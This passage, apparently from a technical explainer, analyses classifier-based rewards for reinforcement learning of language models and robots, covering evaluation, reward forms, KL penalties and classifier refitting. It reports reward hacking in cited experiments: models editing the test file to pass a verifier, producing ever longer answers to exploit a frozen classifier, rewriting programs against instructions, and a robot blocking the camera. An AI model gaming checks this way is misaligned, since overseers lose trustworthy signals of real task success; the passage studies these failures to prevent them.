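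If a share t of GPT-OSS-20B's answers for children had been indistinguishable from the exemplars, the AUC could not have exceeded 1 − t/2. The AUC was 0.910, so t was at most about 18%. Either few of the model's answers were as good as GPT-5.1's, or the classifier recognised something other than quality.

A classifier's AUC can reveal little about whether using it to choose answers will raise the share of good ones. In the earlier example, specialists used contractions in 60% of their answers and the policy in 20%, so a classifier that checks only for contractions has an AUC of 0.70. A classifier that checks only for sources has the same AUC in the worked table with a clean pool. Choosing answers that cite a source raises the share of good ones, but choosing answers with contractions leaves that share unchanged.

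### A test plan

The most important change is to test on a random sample of the policy's outputs, so that good and bad outputs are selected the same way. The graded sample used to estimate the base rate can also be used for this test, provided the developer did not use it to adjust the classifier. At a base rate of 2%, though, 400 outputs include only about eight good ones, and by the usual formula an AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.99. A sample stratified by score finds more good outputs, but the AUC then needs the same weighting as the base rate.

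Graders should not know an output's score or who wrote it. The medical evidence for blinding is weak, but hiding the scores takes almost no effort. Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 1.3 times as high when the people making the final diagnosis knew the test result (interval 1.0 to 1.9). Rutjes and colleagues found that they were 1.1 times as high in studies without full blinding (0.8 to 1.6).

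The developer should also grade every output the same way. In some medical studies, the method used to confirm a diagnosis depended on the result of the test being studied. This inflated the diagnostic odds ratio 2.2-fold in the earlier review (1.5 to 3.3) and 1.6-fold in the later one (0.9 to 2.9). A developer would make the same mistake by sending high-scoring outputs to specialists and checking the rest only briefly. A developer who plans to use the classifier as a filter should also fix the cut-off before seeing the results. Studies that chose it afterwards reported diagnostic odds ratios 1.3 times as high, although the interval (0.8 to 1.9) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

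A classifier whose reward is used to compare answers to the same prompt needs to be tested on such comparisons. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 80% good answers, and half are hard, with 2%. A classifier that detects only whether a prompt is easy has an AUC of 0.90 across all answers, but does no better than chance between two answers to the same prompt. To test for this, the developer samples pairs of answers from the policy, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt, asks graders which is better, and counts how often the classifier scores that answer higher.

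Graders can also help separate the two explanations for PARED's small gain. One group chooses the best of the 16 answers, and a second group compares that choice with a random alternative. If the second group prefers the chosen answer 60% of the time, the answers are too similar for any classifier to do much better, but if it does so 90% of the time, the classifier is missing real differences.

When the size of the score matters, the developer can check the corrected probabilities with a calibration plot. The developer groups the graded outputs by predicted probability and plots each group's share of good outputs against its average prediction. If the classifier predicts 15% for a group of 100 and graders find six good outputs, the 95% interval for the true share is 2.8% to 12.5%, so the prediction is too high. Wiliński and colleagues instead plotted how often answers with a given score were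 exemplars. Such a plot can show that the classifier fits the mixture of exemplars and background, but not that the score measures quality.

The developer should repeat these checks for each kind of prompt, for long and short answers, and for each audience. Rutjes and colleagues warn that a test's accuracy is likely to vary between groups of patients. PARED's overall win rate was 58.2%, but the gain was much clearer for children than for adults. With many small groups, some will look bad by chance, so the developer should collect more labels from any group with a surprising result.

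Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows why one test set may not be enough. The company compared its own filtering of web pages for training language models with two public filters, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. It tested them on a sample of ordinary web pages, a small set of difficult pages picked by hand, and a ranking of about 100 pages.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection AI's filter |
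|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.949 |
| Difficult pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.913 |
| Agreement with the ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.878 |

FineWeb-Edu does better than DCLM on ordinary pages but worse on the difficult, hand-picked ones, so a developer with only the hand-picked set would have preferred DCLM. Reflection AI's own filter had an advantage on ordinary pages because the same language model had labelled both those pages and the filter's training data. The company therefore relied mainly on a test that needs more computing power, in which it trained models on data weighted by each filter. On average, the DCLM data needed 1.35 times as much computing power to give the same result on general web text. For a reward classifier, the equivalent test is a short training run, followed by blind comparisons of the policy's answers from before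 and after the run.

Finally, the developer can ask a second curator to pick exemplars from the same archive without seeing the first curator's choices. In the headings example, 75% of the first curator's exemplars have headings, compared with half of the pool. A classifier that relies only on headings has an AUC of 0.625 on held-out exemplars from that curator, and 0.5 on exemplars from a second curator with no preference for headings. A large drop suggests that the classifier learned the first curator's taste. The second curator might also have picked subtler successes, so the developer should compare the features of the two sets. If both curators like headings, the AUC will not drop, and only graders who judge the content apart from its formatting can reveal the preference.

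## Turning the score into a reward

Once a classifier has passed these tests, the developer must choose which function of its score to use as the reward. The usual choices all rank outputs in the same order, but they differ in how much the reward increases as an output looks more like the exemplars. For most of them, that increase depends on how many background outputs the developer happened to draw.

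### Four forms of the reward

GAIL's original reward was −ln(1 − D), as Wiliński and colleagues note, whereas PARED uses ln D. VARL uses D itself. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), a 2017 successor to GAIL, uses the logit s. The table shows how much extra reward an output earns when its density ratio doubles, for two ratios of exemplars to background outputs:

| Reward | From 0.25 to 0.5, at 1:1 | From 0.25 to 0.5, at 1:10 | From 2 to 4, at 1:1 | From 2 to 4, at 1:10 |
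|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| D | 0.133 | 0.023 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| ln D | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.539 |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.182 | 0.024 | 0.511 | 0.154 |

With s as the reward, doubling an output's density ratio always adds ln 2, because ln(n1/n0) shifts every score by the same amount. The other three rewards are nonlinear in s, so the gain from a doubling depends on both the starting ratio and n1/n0. With D and equal sets, going from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the reward as much as going from 2 to 4. With ten times as many background outputs, the second improvement raises it about five times as much as the first. Two developers with the same exemplars and the same policy would therefore train towards different behaviour if one drew a larger background pool.

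The ratio that matters is the one in the training batches, which can differ from the ratio in the stored data. Damani and colleagues fill VARL's classifier batches with equal numbers of human and model outputs, so the ratio stays 1:1 however many outputs the model writes. A developer with unequal sets can get the same result by subtracting ln(n1/n0) from the logit before applying any of the other functions.

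The logit has no upper or lower limit, so one overconfident score can dominate a training step. Outputs with D = 0.99 and D = 0.9999 have logits of 4.6 and 9.2, while their values of ln D differ by only 0.01. A developer can cap the logit, but should subtract ln(n1/n0) first. Otherwise, the cap will fall in a different place each time the pool changes size.

The usual argument for ln D is that it gives image generators stronger gradients early in training. Wiliński and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't apply to their method. An image generator learns from the slope of the classifier's output, whereas a language model trained by reinforcement learning receives only a number.

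### When a constant cancels

Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. This is a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The policy then maximises

average reward − b · KL

where KL is the average of ln[π(x)/p_ref(x)] over the policy's outputs, π(x) is the policy's probability of giving output x to a certain prompt, and p_ref(x) is the reference model's. The weight b is a single number, unrelated to the b(x) that stood for the background pool in earlier formulas. A smaller b permits larger moves.

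Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the policy that maximises this quantity for any reward R(x):

π*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/b) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant C to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(C/b), so π* stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds even if C differs between prompts, so the prompt constants that matched training leaves undetermined don't affect π*. A developer who gives one reward s per response can therefore ignore ln(n1/n0) and, with a clean pool, the intercept correction.

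Many training algorithms remove constants a second time. In GRPO, which both PARED and VARL use, the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes any constant. In the standard version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out, it then divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any overall scale.

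Neither step corrects a reward that is a nonlinear function of s. Suppose four answers have density ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4. If the reward is s, their standardised rewards are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26 at any sampling ratio. If the reward is D, the best answer's standardised reward rises from 1.24 at 1:1 to 1.48 at 1:10, while the second-best answer's falls from 0.69 to 0.34. Changing the intercept adds the same constant to every answer's s, but it changes D, ln D and −ln(1 − D) by amounts that differ between answers.

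All four reward forms rank answers in the same order, so any of them works for choosing the best of several answers, with no correction needed. An added constant matters when the developer applies a threshold to the score, sums rewards over a varying number of steps, or multiplies the reward by something else.

### The best policy copies the exemplars

Suppose that the reward is s and the background pool consists of the reference model's own answers. Write p_E(x) for how common output x is among the exemplars. The density ratio is then p_E(x)/p_ref(x), and with b = 1 the formula for the best policy gives

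π*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(s(x)) = p_ref(x) · (n1/n0) · p_E(x)/p_ref(x) = (n1/n0) · p_E(x)

Dividing by the total removes n1/n0 and leaves π*(x) = p_E(x), so the best policy gives each output exactly as often as it occurs among the exemplars. Any other policy π scores lower by exactly b times the KL divergence of π from π*, an identity stated by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Training on s with b = 1 therefore amounts to reducing the policy's divergence from the exemplars. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also associates AIRL's logit reward with this divergence.

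A policy trained to copy the exemplars copies only what the classifier can detect, so it can still produce many bad outputs. In the worked example with a base rate of 40%, 60% of exemplars cite a source, compared with 36% of all outputs. If citing a source is the only feature, the trained policy also cites one 60% of the time. But only two thirds of outputs that cite a source are good, as are a quarter of those that don't, so the share of good outputs rises from 40% to 50% rather than to 100%.

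The result also requires a mixed pool. With a clean pool, the density ratios are 3 for outputs that cite a source and 0.5 for the rest, so the odds of citing one rise from 0.5625 to 3.375. The policy then cites sources 77% of the time, more often than the exemplars do. Finally, because the formula multiplies p_ref(x), an output the reference model never gives stays at zero probability whatever its reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan make this point about a related method, which can reweight the kinds of output a reference model produces but cannot restore a kind the model has lost. This may partly explain why PARED worked better on a model already fine-tuned on the exemplars.

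### A small penalty weight amplifies the bias

The trained policy reproduces selection bias in the exemplars as closely as it reproduces their other features. In the headings example, 50% of the reference model's outputs and 75% of the exemplars use headings, so at b = 1 the trained policy uses headings 75% of the time.

For other values of b, the same derivation gives

π*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · [p_E(x)/p_ref(x)]^(1/b)

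so halving b squares the density ratio's effect. The ratio is 1.5 for outputs with headings and 0.5 for outputs without, which makes the odds of using headings 3^(1/b). The table adds citing a source, with a base rate of 40% and a mixed pool, and assumes that headings and sources are unrelated.

| | Uses headings | Cites a source | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 36% | 40% |
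| Trained with b = 1 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Trained with b = 0.5 | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Trained with b = 0.25 | 98.8% | 96.6% | 65% |

Lowering b improves the outputs by amplifying the preference for sources, but it also amplifies the preference for headings, and no value of b does one without the other. At b = 0.25, almost every output has headings, a uniformity that neither the reference model nor the exemplars had. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds a similar effect more generally, showing that with a weak penalty the best policy itself tends to concentrate on few outputs, so a model can lose variety even when training succeeds.

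*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also argues for keeping the weight at 1, in the case of rewards learned from people's comparisons. It proposes adding a term for the variety of the policy's answers and fixing its weight at 1 instead of tuning it, so that the policy matches the spread of people's preferences and does not collapse onto the most popular answer.

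The size of the logits matters as much as b. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the KL weight by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so doubling the reward alone has the same effect as halving b. A network whose logits are twice their correct size would raise headings to 90% at b = 1, and a developer who checked only the classifier's ranking would not detect the error.

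The other reward forms give smaller shifts than the logit at b = 1. With equal sets, headings reach 64% under ln D, 62.5% under −ln(1 − D) and 57% under D. With ten background outputs per exemplar, the figures are 73%, 52% and 52%. These rewards also weaken the preference for sources, so they aren't less biased. They act like the logit with a larger b that varies with the sampling ratio.

In practice b is often far below 1. Damani and colleagues used 0.001 for stories and no KL penalty for their other two tasks. With a fixed logit reward, b = 0.001 would make the best policy use headings in effectively every answer. But training usually stops before reaching the optimum, and VARL refits its classifier as the policy changes, which alters the reward whenever a habit becomes too common.

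### Episodes of varying length

In robotics, a classifier usually scores every step of an attempt, and the robot maximises the total. Adding a constant c to each reward then adds c times the number of steps to the total, so it affects how long the robot continues the attempt.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how this could make imitation learning fail. Their smallest example has a start state, a middle state and a goal state. The expert moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A second path goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again, and then to the goal.

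A classifier trained to tell these two paths apart gives the move from start to middle D = 1/2, because that move makes up half of the moves on each path. The move to the goal gets D = 2/3, because it is half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the other path's. The move back gets D = 0, because the expert never makes it. The reward for each move is −ln(1 − D), and it counts 1% less for every step before it.

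| Path | Rewards in order | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.693, 1.099 | 1.78 |
| With the detour | 0.693, 0, 0.693, 1.099 | 2.44 |

Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the detour still has the higher return. For the expert's path to have the higher return, the first move's reward would have to be less than about 2% of the final move's.

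With a reward that is never negative, such as −ln(1 − D), an extra step never lowers the total, so a robot can gain by circling near the expert's path without finishing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated that if every expert move earns the same reward and other moves earn nothing, alternating forever between expert moves and other moves earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor is at least 0.618. Robotics researchers typically use a discount factor of about 0.99.

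ln D is never positive, so each step costs something and the robot gains by ending the episode early. This helps if the only way to end it is to finish the task, but not if the robot can also fall over. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the penalty is harmful in tasks that consist of staying upright, because the robot needs to explore for longer early in training.

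The sign of a reward can produce some success even when the classifier has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues tested an untrained classifier that returned 0.5 for everything on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling. With the reward −ln(1 − D), the robot earned 0.693 for each step it stayed up and reached about a third of the expert's performance. It did better than a robot trained to copy the expert's actions, although its own training used no demonstrations. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

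The logit can be positive or negative, and Jena and colleagues call it a neutral reward for that reason. In their idealised analysis, expert moves earn R and others earn −R, so neither looping nor quitting beats finishing. But this neutrality depends on the intercept. Compare a robot that imitates the expert perfectly for 100 steps, with D = 0.5 throughout, and one that falls at the first step, with D = 0.1. Ignoring discounting, their totals are:

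| Reward | 100 good steps | One bad step | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D), equal sets | 69.3 | 0.1 | 100 good steps |
| ln D, equal sets | −69.3 | −2.3 | One bad step |
| s, equal sets | 0 | −2.2 | 100 good steps |
| s, ten background steps per expert step | −230 | −4.5 | One bad step |

In the last row, having ten background steps per expert step subtracts ln 10 = 2.3 from the logit at every step, so the robot gets more reward by falling at once. The reverse ratio would add 2.3 and encourage the robot to prolong the episode. Subtracting ln(n1/n0) removes this effect, but not a second one that Kostrikov and colleagues describe. Early in training, the classifier can easily distinguish the robot from the expert, so most logits are negative and the robot learns to end episodes before it learns to imitate.

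Their fix removes the assumption behind all these failures, that the robot earns no reward after an episode ends. They add a state that the robot enters when the episode ends and never leaves, include it in both the expert's data and the robot's, and let the classifier learn a reward for it. In the three-state example, suppose this final state gets D = 0.5 and the other rewards stay the same. Each step there then earns 0.693. The detour delays arrival by two steps, which loses 1.35 in discounted reward, more than the 0.66 the detour gains.

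They tested the fix on a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. The task was to reach a block, or push one against another, as quickly as possible. The arm failed completely with −ln(1 − D) and no reward for the final state, despite 600 demonstrations, but quickly learned to imitate them with the fix.

Jena and colleagues object that the state added by the 2018 fix records only that the episode is over, so reaching the goal and stepping into lava look the same afterwards. In their small grid worlds with such failures, both ln D and the 2018 fix settled on worse policies than the logit did. They ran each method only three times and used their own version of the fix, so this ranking is less certain than their argument about the added state.

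Giving a language model one reward for a whole response avoids this problem, since every response counts as a single step. The problem returns if a developer scores each step of the model's work and adds up the scores. The model could then raise its total by padding its work or giving up early, depending on the intercept.

### Multiplying by a verifier's verdict

VARL multiplies the classifier's score by the verdict of the program that checks the output:

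reward = V · D

V is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. The average reward is therefore the pass rate multiplied by the average of D among passing outputs. Damani and colleagues considered several functions of D for this product and set two requirements.

The average reward for passing outputs must be positive, or raising the pass rate would not raise the total. The logit doesn't meet this condition, because with an ideal classifier and equal-sized sets, its average over the policy's passing outputs cannot exceed zero. For example, a passing answer with D = 0.3 would earn −0.85, while a failing one earns 0, so the policy would do better to fail. PARED's reward would have the same problem, since ln D is never positive.

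The reward for a single output should also have limits, because very large values make training noisy and could swamp the verifier. This rules out −ln(1 − D) and the square root of the odds, D/(1 − D), which are positive but can grow without limit. D itself always lies between 0 and 1. For an ideal classifier and equal sets, its average over passing outputs is

1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the sum of (p_E − π)²/(p_E + π) over all outputs

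Here π refers to the policy's passing outputs. Δ is 0 when they match the human outputs exactly and 2 when the two never overlap. So the highest possible average reward is 0.5, for a policy that always passes and whose outputs the classifier can't distinguish from human outputs.

Two more choices keep the classifier focused on style. First, it trains only on model outputs that pass the check, since its score has no effect on the rest. If it also trained on failed outputs, it could separate the two sets by spotting obvious mistakes and learn little about style. Second, it sees only selected features of each output, which Damani and colleagues call a feature map. For stories, it sees the brief descriptions mentioned earlier, and for code, it sees the final program without the model's reasoning.

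On bug fixing, training on the tests alone also produced high accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to, while VARL's small edits passed about as often. In the story experiment, the verifier was a judge model that chose between the policy's story and a human one. VARL raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different judge. Training on the verifier alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories.

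In the third experiment, the model could cheat the verifier. It had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the file that tested it. Training on the test result alone led the model to edit the test file. With VARL, the share of cheating answers rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the classifier classified cheating answers as the model's and gave them a lower reward.

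That explains why cheating fell, but not why it fell so far. Another model wrote the demonstrations, and a tenth of them also contained cheating. Once fewer than a tenth of the policy's passing answers cheated, an ideal classifier would have scored cheating answers above 0.5 and encouraged more of them. Either the classifier wasn't ideal, or the policy cheated in a different way from the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues say that VARL will not always prevent cheating.

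They also tested whether a KL penalty could prevent cheating. A model fine-tuned on the demonstrations and then trained on the test result cheated more than 96% of the time at penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. They argue that the penalty works token by token, so a cheating answer made of familiar pieces incurs only a small penalty. The weights were very small. Even at 0.01, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of an output by e^100 at the optimum, so the experiment doesn't show how a much stronger penalty would perform.

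### The intercept sets the balance of correctness and style

Damani and colleagues consider the product advantageous because it needs no coefficient to balance correctness against style. Using a sum, V + D, instead made little difference on bug fixing. The sum worked worse on the number task because a cheating answer kept its reward for passing even when the classifier flagged it.

But the product does contain such a coefficient, in the classifier's intercept. Suppose that a policy can repair a program in two ways. A small edit has a density ratio of 4 and passes half the time. A complete rewrite has a density ratio of 0.5 and passes 90% of the time. Shifting the logit by ln 10, or about 2.3, in either direction gives:

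| Shift in the logit | D, small edit | D, rewrite | Average reward, small edit | Average reward, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| +2.3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

With sets of equal size and no shift in the intercept, the small edit gets a higher reward than the rewrite. Raising the intercept brings D close to 1 for both repairs, so the difference in reward comes mainly from the pass rate, and the rewrite scores higher. Lowering the intercept makes D almost proportional to the density ratio, and the small edit's reward is more than three times the rewrite's.

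The slope of ln D with respect to the logit is 1 − D, so a 1% rise in an output's density ratio raises its average reward by (1 − D)%, while a 1% rise in its chance of passing raises it by 1%. When D is 0.5, a proportional change in style therefore has half the effect of the same change in correctness. A lower intercept can make the two effects nearly equal, but the effect of style never exceeds that of correctness.

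VARL's equal batches fix the intercept at one point on this scale. A developer would unintentionally shift the balance towards style by training the same classifier with ten model outputs per human one, or by correcting the intercept for a base rate of 2%. That correction lowers the logit by 3.89 and turns a D of 0.5 into 0.02, making the reward 25 times smaller. VARL doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so nothing would restore the reward's original size, and any KL penalty would weigh 25 times as much relative to the reward. With a verifier in the product, the developer should therefore choose the intercept by comparing pass rates and style in short training runs at several values.

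## Refitting the classifier as the policy changes

A policy changes in response to the classifier's score, unlike the patients in a case-control study. It produces more of whatever scored well, so its outputs drift away from the background pool. The developer can then keep the old classifier, adjust it for a new base rate, or refit it against the policy's new outputs.

### Updating only the base rate

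Adjusting the base rate is cheap because it needs no new labels. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave a method for doing this, with a case-control study as their opening example. For a classifier trained with a clean pool, it works as follows:

1. Take the share of exemplars in the training set as a first estimate of t.
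2. Correct each new output's probability for that estimate, which is the intercept shift described earlier.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average becomes the new estimate of t. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops changing.

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 artificial examples of each class, then tested it on data with different class shares. When 10% of the test data were positive, their method estimated the share at 14.7% on average. Adjusting for the estimated share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given.

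*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts this among the best methods, but notes that the classifier must be calibrated and reasonably accurate. Rescaling the logits may not be enough to calibrate it. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that after rescaling, a network's average predictions still differed systematically from the true class shares.

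The method also assumes label shift, meaning that the share of good outputs changes while good outputs and bad outputs each keep their own distribution. This is reasonable when the same disease becomes more common. Training on a reward breaks the assumption. If R(x) is the reward and b the KL weight, the formula for the best policy gives

new p(x|good) ∝ old p(x|good) · exp(R(x)/b)

and the same holds for bad outputs. Each group keeps its distribution only if every output in it earns the same reward.

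In the worked example with a base rate of 40%, training on the mixed-pool logit with b = 1 raises the share of outputs that cite a source from 36% to 60%. The policy could produce this increase by writing more answers of the kind that already cited sources, or by adding sources to answers that would otherwise have had none, without improving those answers.

| | Before training | More answers of the old source-citing kind | Sources added to other answers |
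|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| Good, among outputs that cite a source | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Good, among all outputs | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Share of good outputs the old classifier predicts | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Share that base-rate updating estimates | 40% | 100% | 100% |

Before training, 60% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones cited a source. If those figures still held, every output would have to be good for 60% of them to cite a source. The updating method's estimate of the share of good outputs therefore rises from 40% to 50%, 58%, 65% and on towards 100%. In the middle column, the old classifier was right and the update makes it wrong. In the last column, the classifier is wrong both before and after the update. Without grades, the developer can't tell which column applies.

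*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* also warns that updating the class shares may fail when the distributions within the classes change. Its method divides each class into subclasses and lets their shares vary. This accounts for a policy that changes how often it produces familiar kinds of output, but not for one that starts producing a new kind.

### A frozen reward and a refitted one

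Wiliński and colleagues tested the effect of leaving the classifier unchanged. They trained two policies with PARED. Both started from the Qwen model already fine-tuned on the 4,000 exemplars, and both used the same eight features and the same procedure for the first fit. One run kept its first classifier for all 1,250 training steps. In the other, after a short warm-up, the researchers refitted the classifier with every new batch of policy answers. Each refit gave half the weight to the original data and half to answers from the last 30 steps and their matching exemplars, with newer answers counting more.

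| | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average answer length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Held-out AUC near the end of training | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The exemplars averaged 532 tokens. An AUC of 0.076 means that a random exemplar outscored a random policy answer about 8% of the time, so the classifier usually scored the policy's long answers above the exemplars. The fine-tuned model had a win rate of 79.0% before this training, so training with the frozen reward undid much of the gain from fine-tuning. When a judge compared the two trained policies directly, the one trained with the refitted classifier won 84.2% of the time, excluding ties.

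The classifier's weights showed before policy training began that it would reward longer answers. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the weights on length and its square were 2.57 and 2.75 for adult readers, and 3.75 and 0.88 for children. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore adds 2.4 to the adult logit and 2.0 to the child one, multiplying the odds of "exemplar" by about eleven and eight. The reward for length was smaller for more helpful answers (interaction weights of −1.78 for adults and −4.52 for children) and larger for more harmless ones (+2.68 and +4.32). These effects largely cancel for an answer with equal scores on both, so the reward for length remains.

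Removing length from the features also prevented the problem, and the two schedules then hardly differed. The win rate was 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with refitting when starting from the fine-tuned model, and 83.2% and 84.6% when starting from the original model. Refitting mattered when length was included because the policy could exploit it, but a developer can't always know in advance which feature a policy will exploit.

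With length included, the frozen run that started from the original model didn't produce ever longer answers either. Its win rate was 67.0%, against 72.1% with refitting, and a direct comparison of the two policies was inconclusive. This run may have avoided ever longer answers because its classifier had clearer differences to learn from. The original model's answers differed clearly from the exemplars (AUC 0.83), while the fine-tuned model's were almost indistinguishable from them (0.52). The frozen classifier for the fine-tuned model may therefore have relied on slight differences that didn't hold for much longer answers.

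Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its answers. When they trained a classifier on a small model's answers and then froze it, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they trained the classifier alongside the small model, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

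### Drawing controls from the current policy

Refitting resembles density sampling, which draws controls from the people still at risk at each moment. The exemplars, however, stay the same throughout, whereas new cases keep arising in a medical study. With an ideal classifier, equal sets and π_t for the policy in round t, the logit is

s_t(x) = ln[p_E(x)/π_t(x)]

In the headings example, 75% of exemplars have headings. The classifier's weight on headings is 1.10 when the policy uses them in half of its outputs, zero at 75%, and −1.10 at 90%. Refitting therefore keeps the policy from using headings in nearly all its outputs, as it would with a frozen logit and a small KL weight. But the policy still ends up near 75% when only half of good outputs have headings, so refitting doesn't remove the curators' bias.

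A pool of only the latest outputs can make the reward unstable. If the policy stops making some mistake, that mistake disappears from the pool, and the classifier may no longer penalise it. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) therefore filled half of each classifier batch with answers from earlier policies, each paired with the exemplar for the same prompt. They still trained the policy only on new answers.

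In their example, answers are of two kinds, A and B. The exemplars are 80% A and the current policy's answers are 20% A, so the classifier's logit is ln 16 = 2.77 higher for A than for B. If earlier policies gave A half the time, a pool of equal parts old and new answers is 35% A, and the difference shrinks to 2.01. Mixing in old answers therefore makes the reward less sensitive to one round's outputs.

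Old answers in the pool also introduce a bias. Suppose the policy now gives A 80% of the time, matching the exemplars, but half of the pool dates from when it gave A 50% of the time. The pool is then 65% A, and the logit is 0.77 higher for A than for other answers, so the reward keeps pushing the policy towards A. The push fades only as newer answers replace the old ones.

In experiments with two small models, three judges and four sets of test questions, mixing in old answers raised average performance by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over using new answers alone. The classifier's accuracy on new answers dipped below chance once with the mix, compared with six times without it. Such a dip is a brief version of the reversal in PARED's frozen run.

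Another compromise is to refit the classifier only when the policy can fool it fairly often. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to play chords along with a musician. Its reward includes −ln(1 − D), and after an initial phase the classifier updates only while the average of that term is above 1.0. A single output earns 1.0 when D is about 0.63.

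### When the pool fills with good outputs

As the policy improves, more of its outputs are good, but an ordinary classifier is still trained to label them all as background. In the worked example with a mixed pool, the weight on citing a source falls from ln 5.71 = 1.74 at a base rate of 2% to ln 1.38 = 0.32 at 80%. The weight on a difference in origin doesn't shrink in this way. For example, the contractions that distinguish specialists' answers from the policy's keep a weight of 1.79 at any base rate. The reward therefore depends more on such irrelevant differences as the policy improves, until the policy copies them too.

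Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, identified this problem in robotics, where a classifier could tell the expert's camera images from the robot's by details such as lighting. They treated the robot's attempts as a mixed pool and corrected the training loss accordingly.

Write L1(S) for the average loss on a set S if every output in it should have the label "good", and L0(S) if every output should have the label "bad". With labels for everything, the classifier would minimise

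risk = t · L1(good) + (1 − t) · L0(bad)

The developer has no set of known bad outputs. But the pool is a mixture of good and bad ones, so

L0(pool) = t · L0(good) + (1 − t) · L0(bad)

Solving for the last term, substituting it into the risk and using the exemplars to represent good outputs gives

corrected risk = t · L1(exemplars) + L0(pool) − t · L0(exemplars)

A large neural network can exploit this formula by memorising its data. Suppose t is 0.5 and the network gives every exemplar D = 0.99 and every pool output D = 0.01. Then L0(exemplars) is 4.6 and L0(pool) is 0.01, so the last two terms add up to about −2.3. Those terms estimate the loss on bad outputs, which can't be negative, and greater confidence would push them lower still. The non-negative form, which Kiryo and colleagues introduced in 2017, sets a floor:

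t · L1(exemplars) + max(0, L0(pool) − t · L0(exemplars))

Xu and Denil allow the floor to sit slightly below zero, since small training batches make the estimate noisy.

They added this loss to GAIL and tested it on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. All versions of GAIL walked nearly as well as the expert. In lifting, plain GAIL failed from the start. GAIL with heavily altered training images, a common defence against overfitting, did better, but GAIL with the added loss learned faster and came close to the expert. In stacking, the version with the added loss did best by a wide margin but did not master the task.

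A test on expert recordings kept out of training showed why. As lifting practice continued, ordinary GAIL identified fewer of the successes in these recordings, though it still identified those it had trained on. The corrected classifier identified both throughout.

Xu and Denil used the same loss to cancel an ordinary reward model's reward wherever an image looked unlike the model's training images. One policy trained without this safeguard learned to block the camera's view of the cubes, because the reward model gave high scores when the view was blocked. With the safeguard, the robot lifted the banana about as well as one trained on the true reward.

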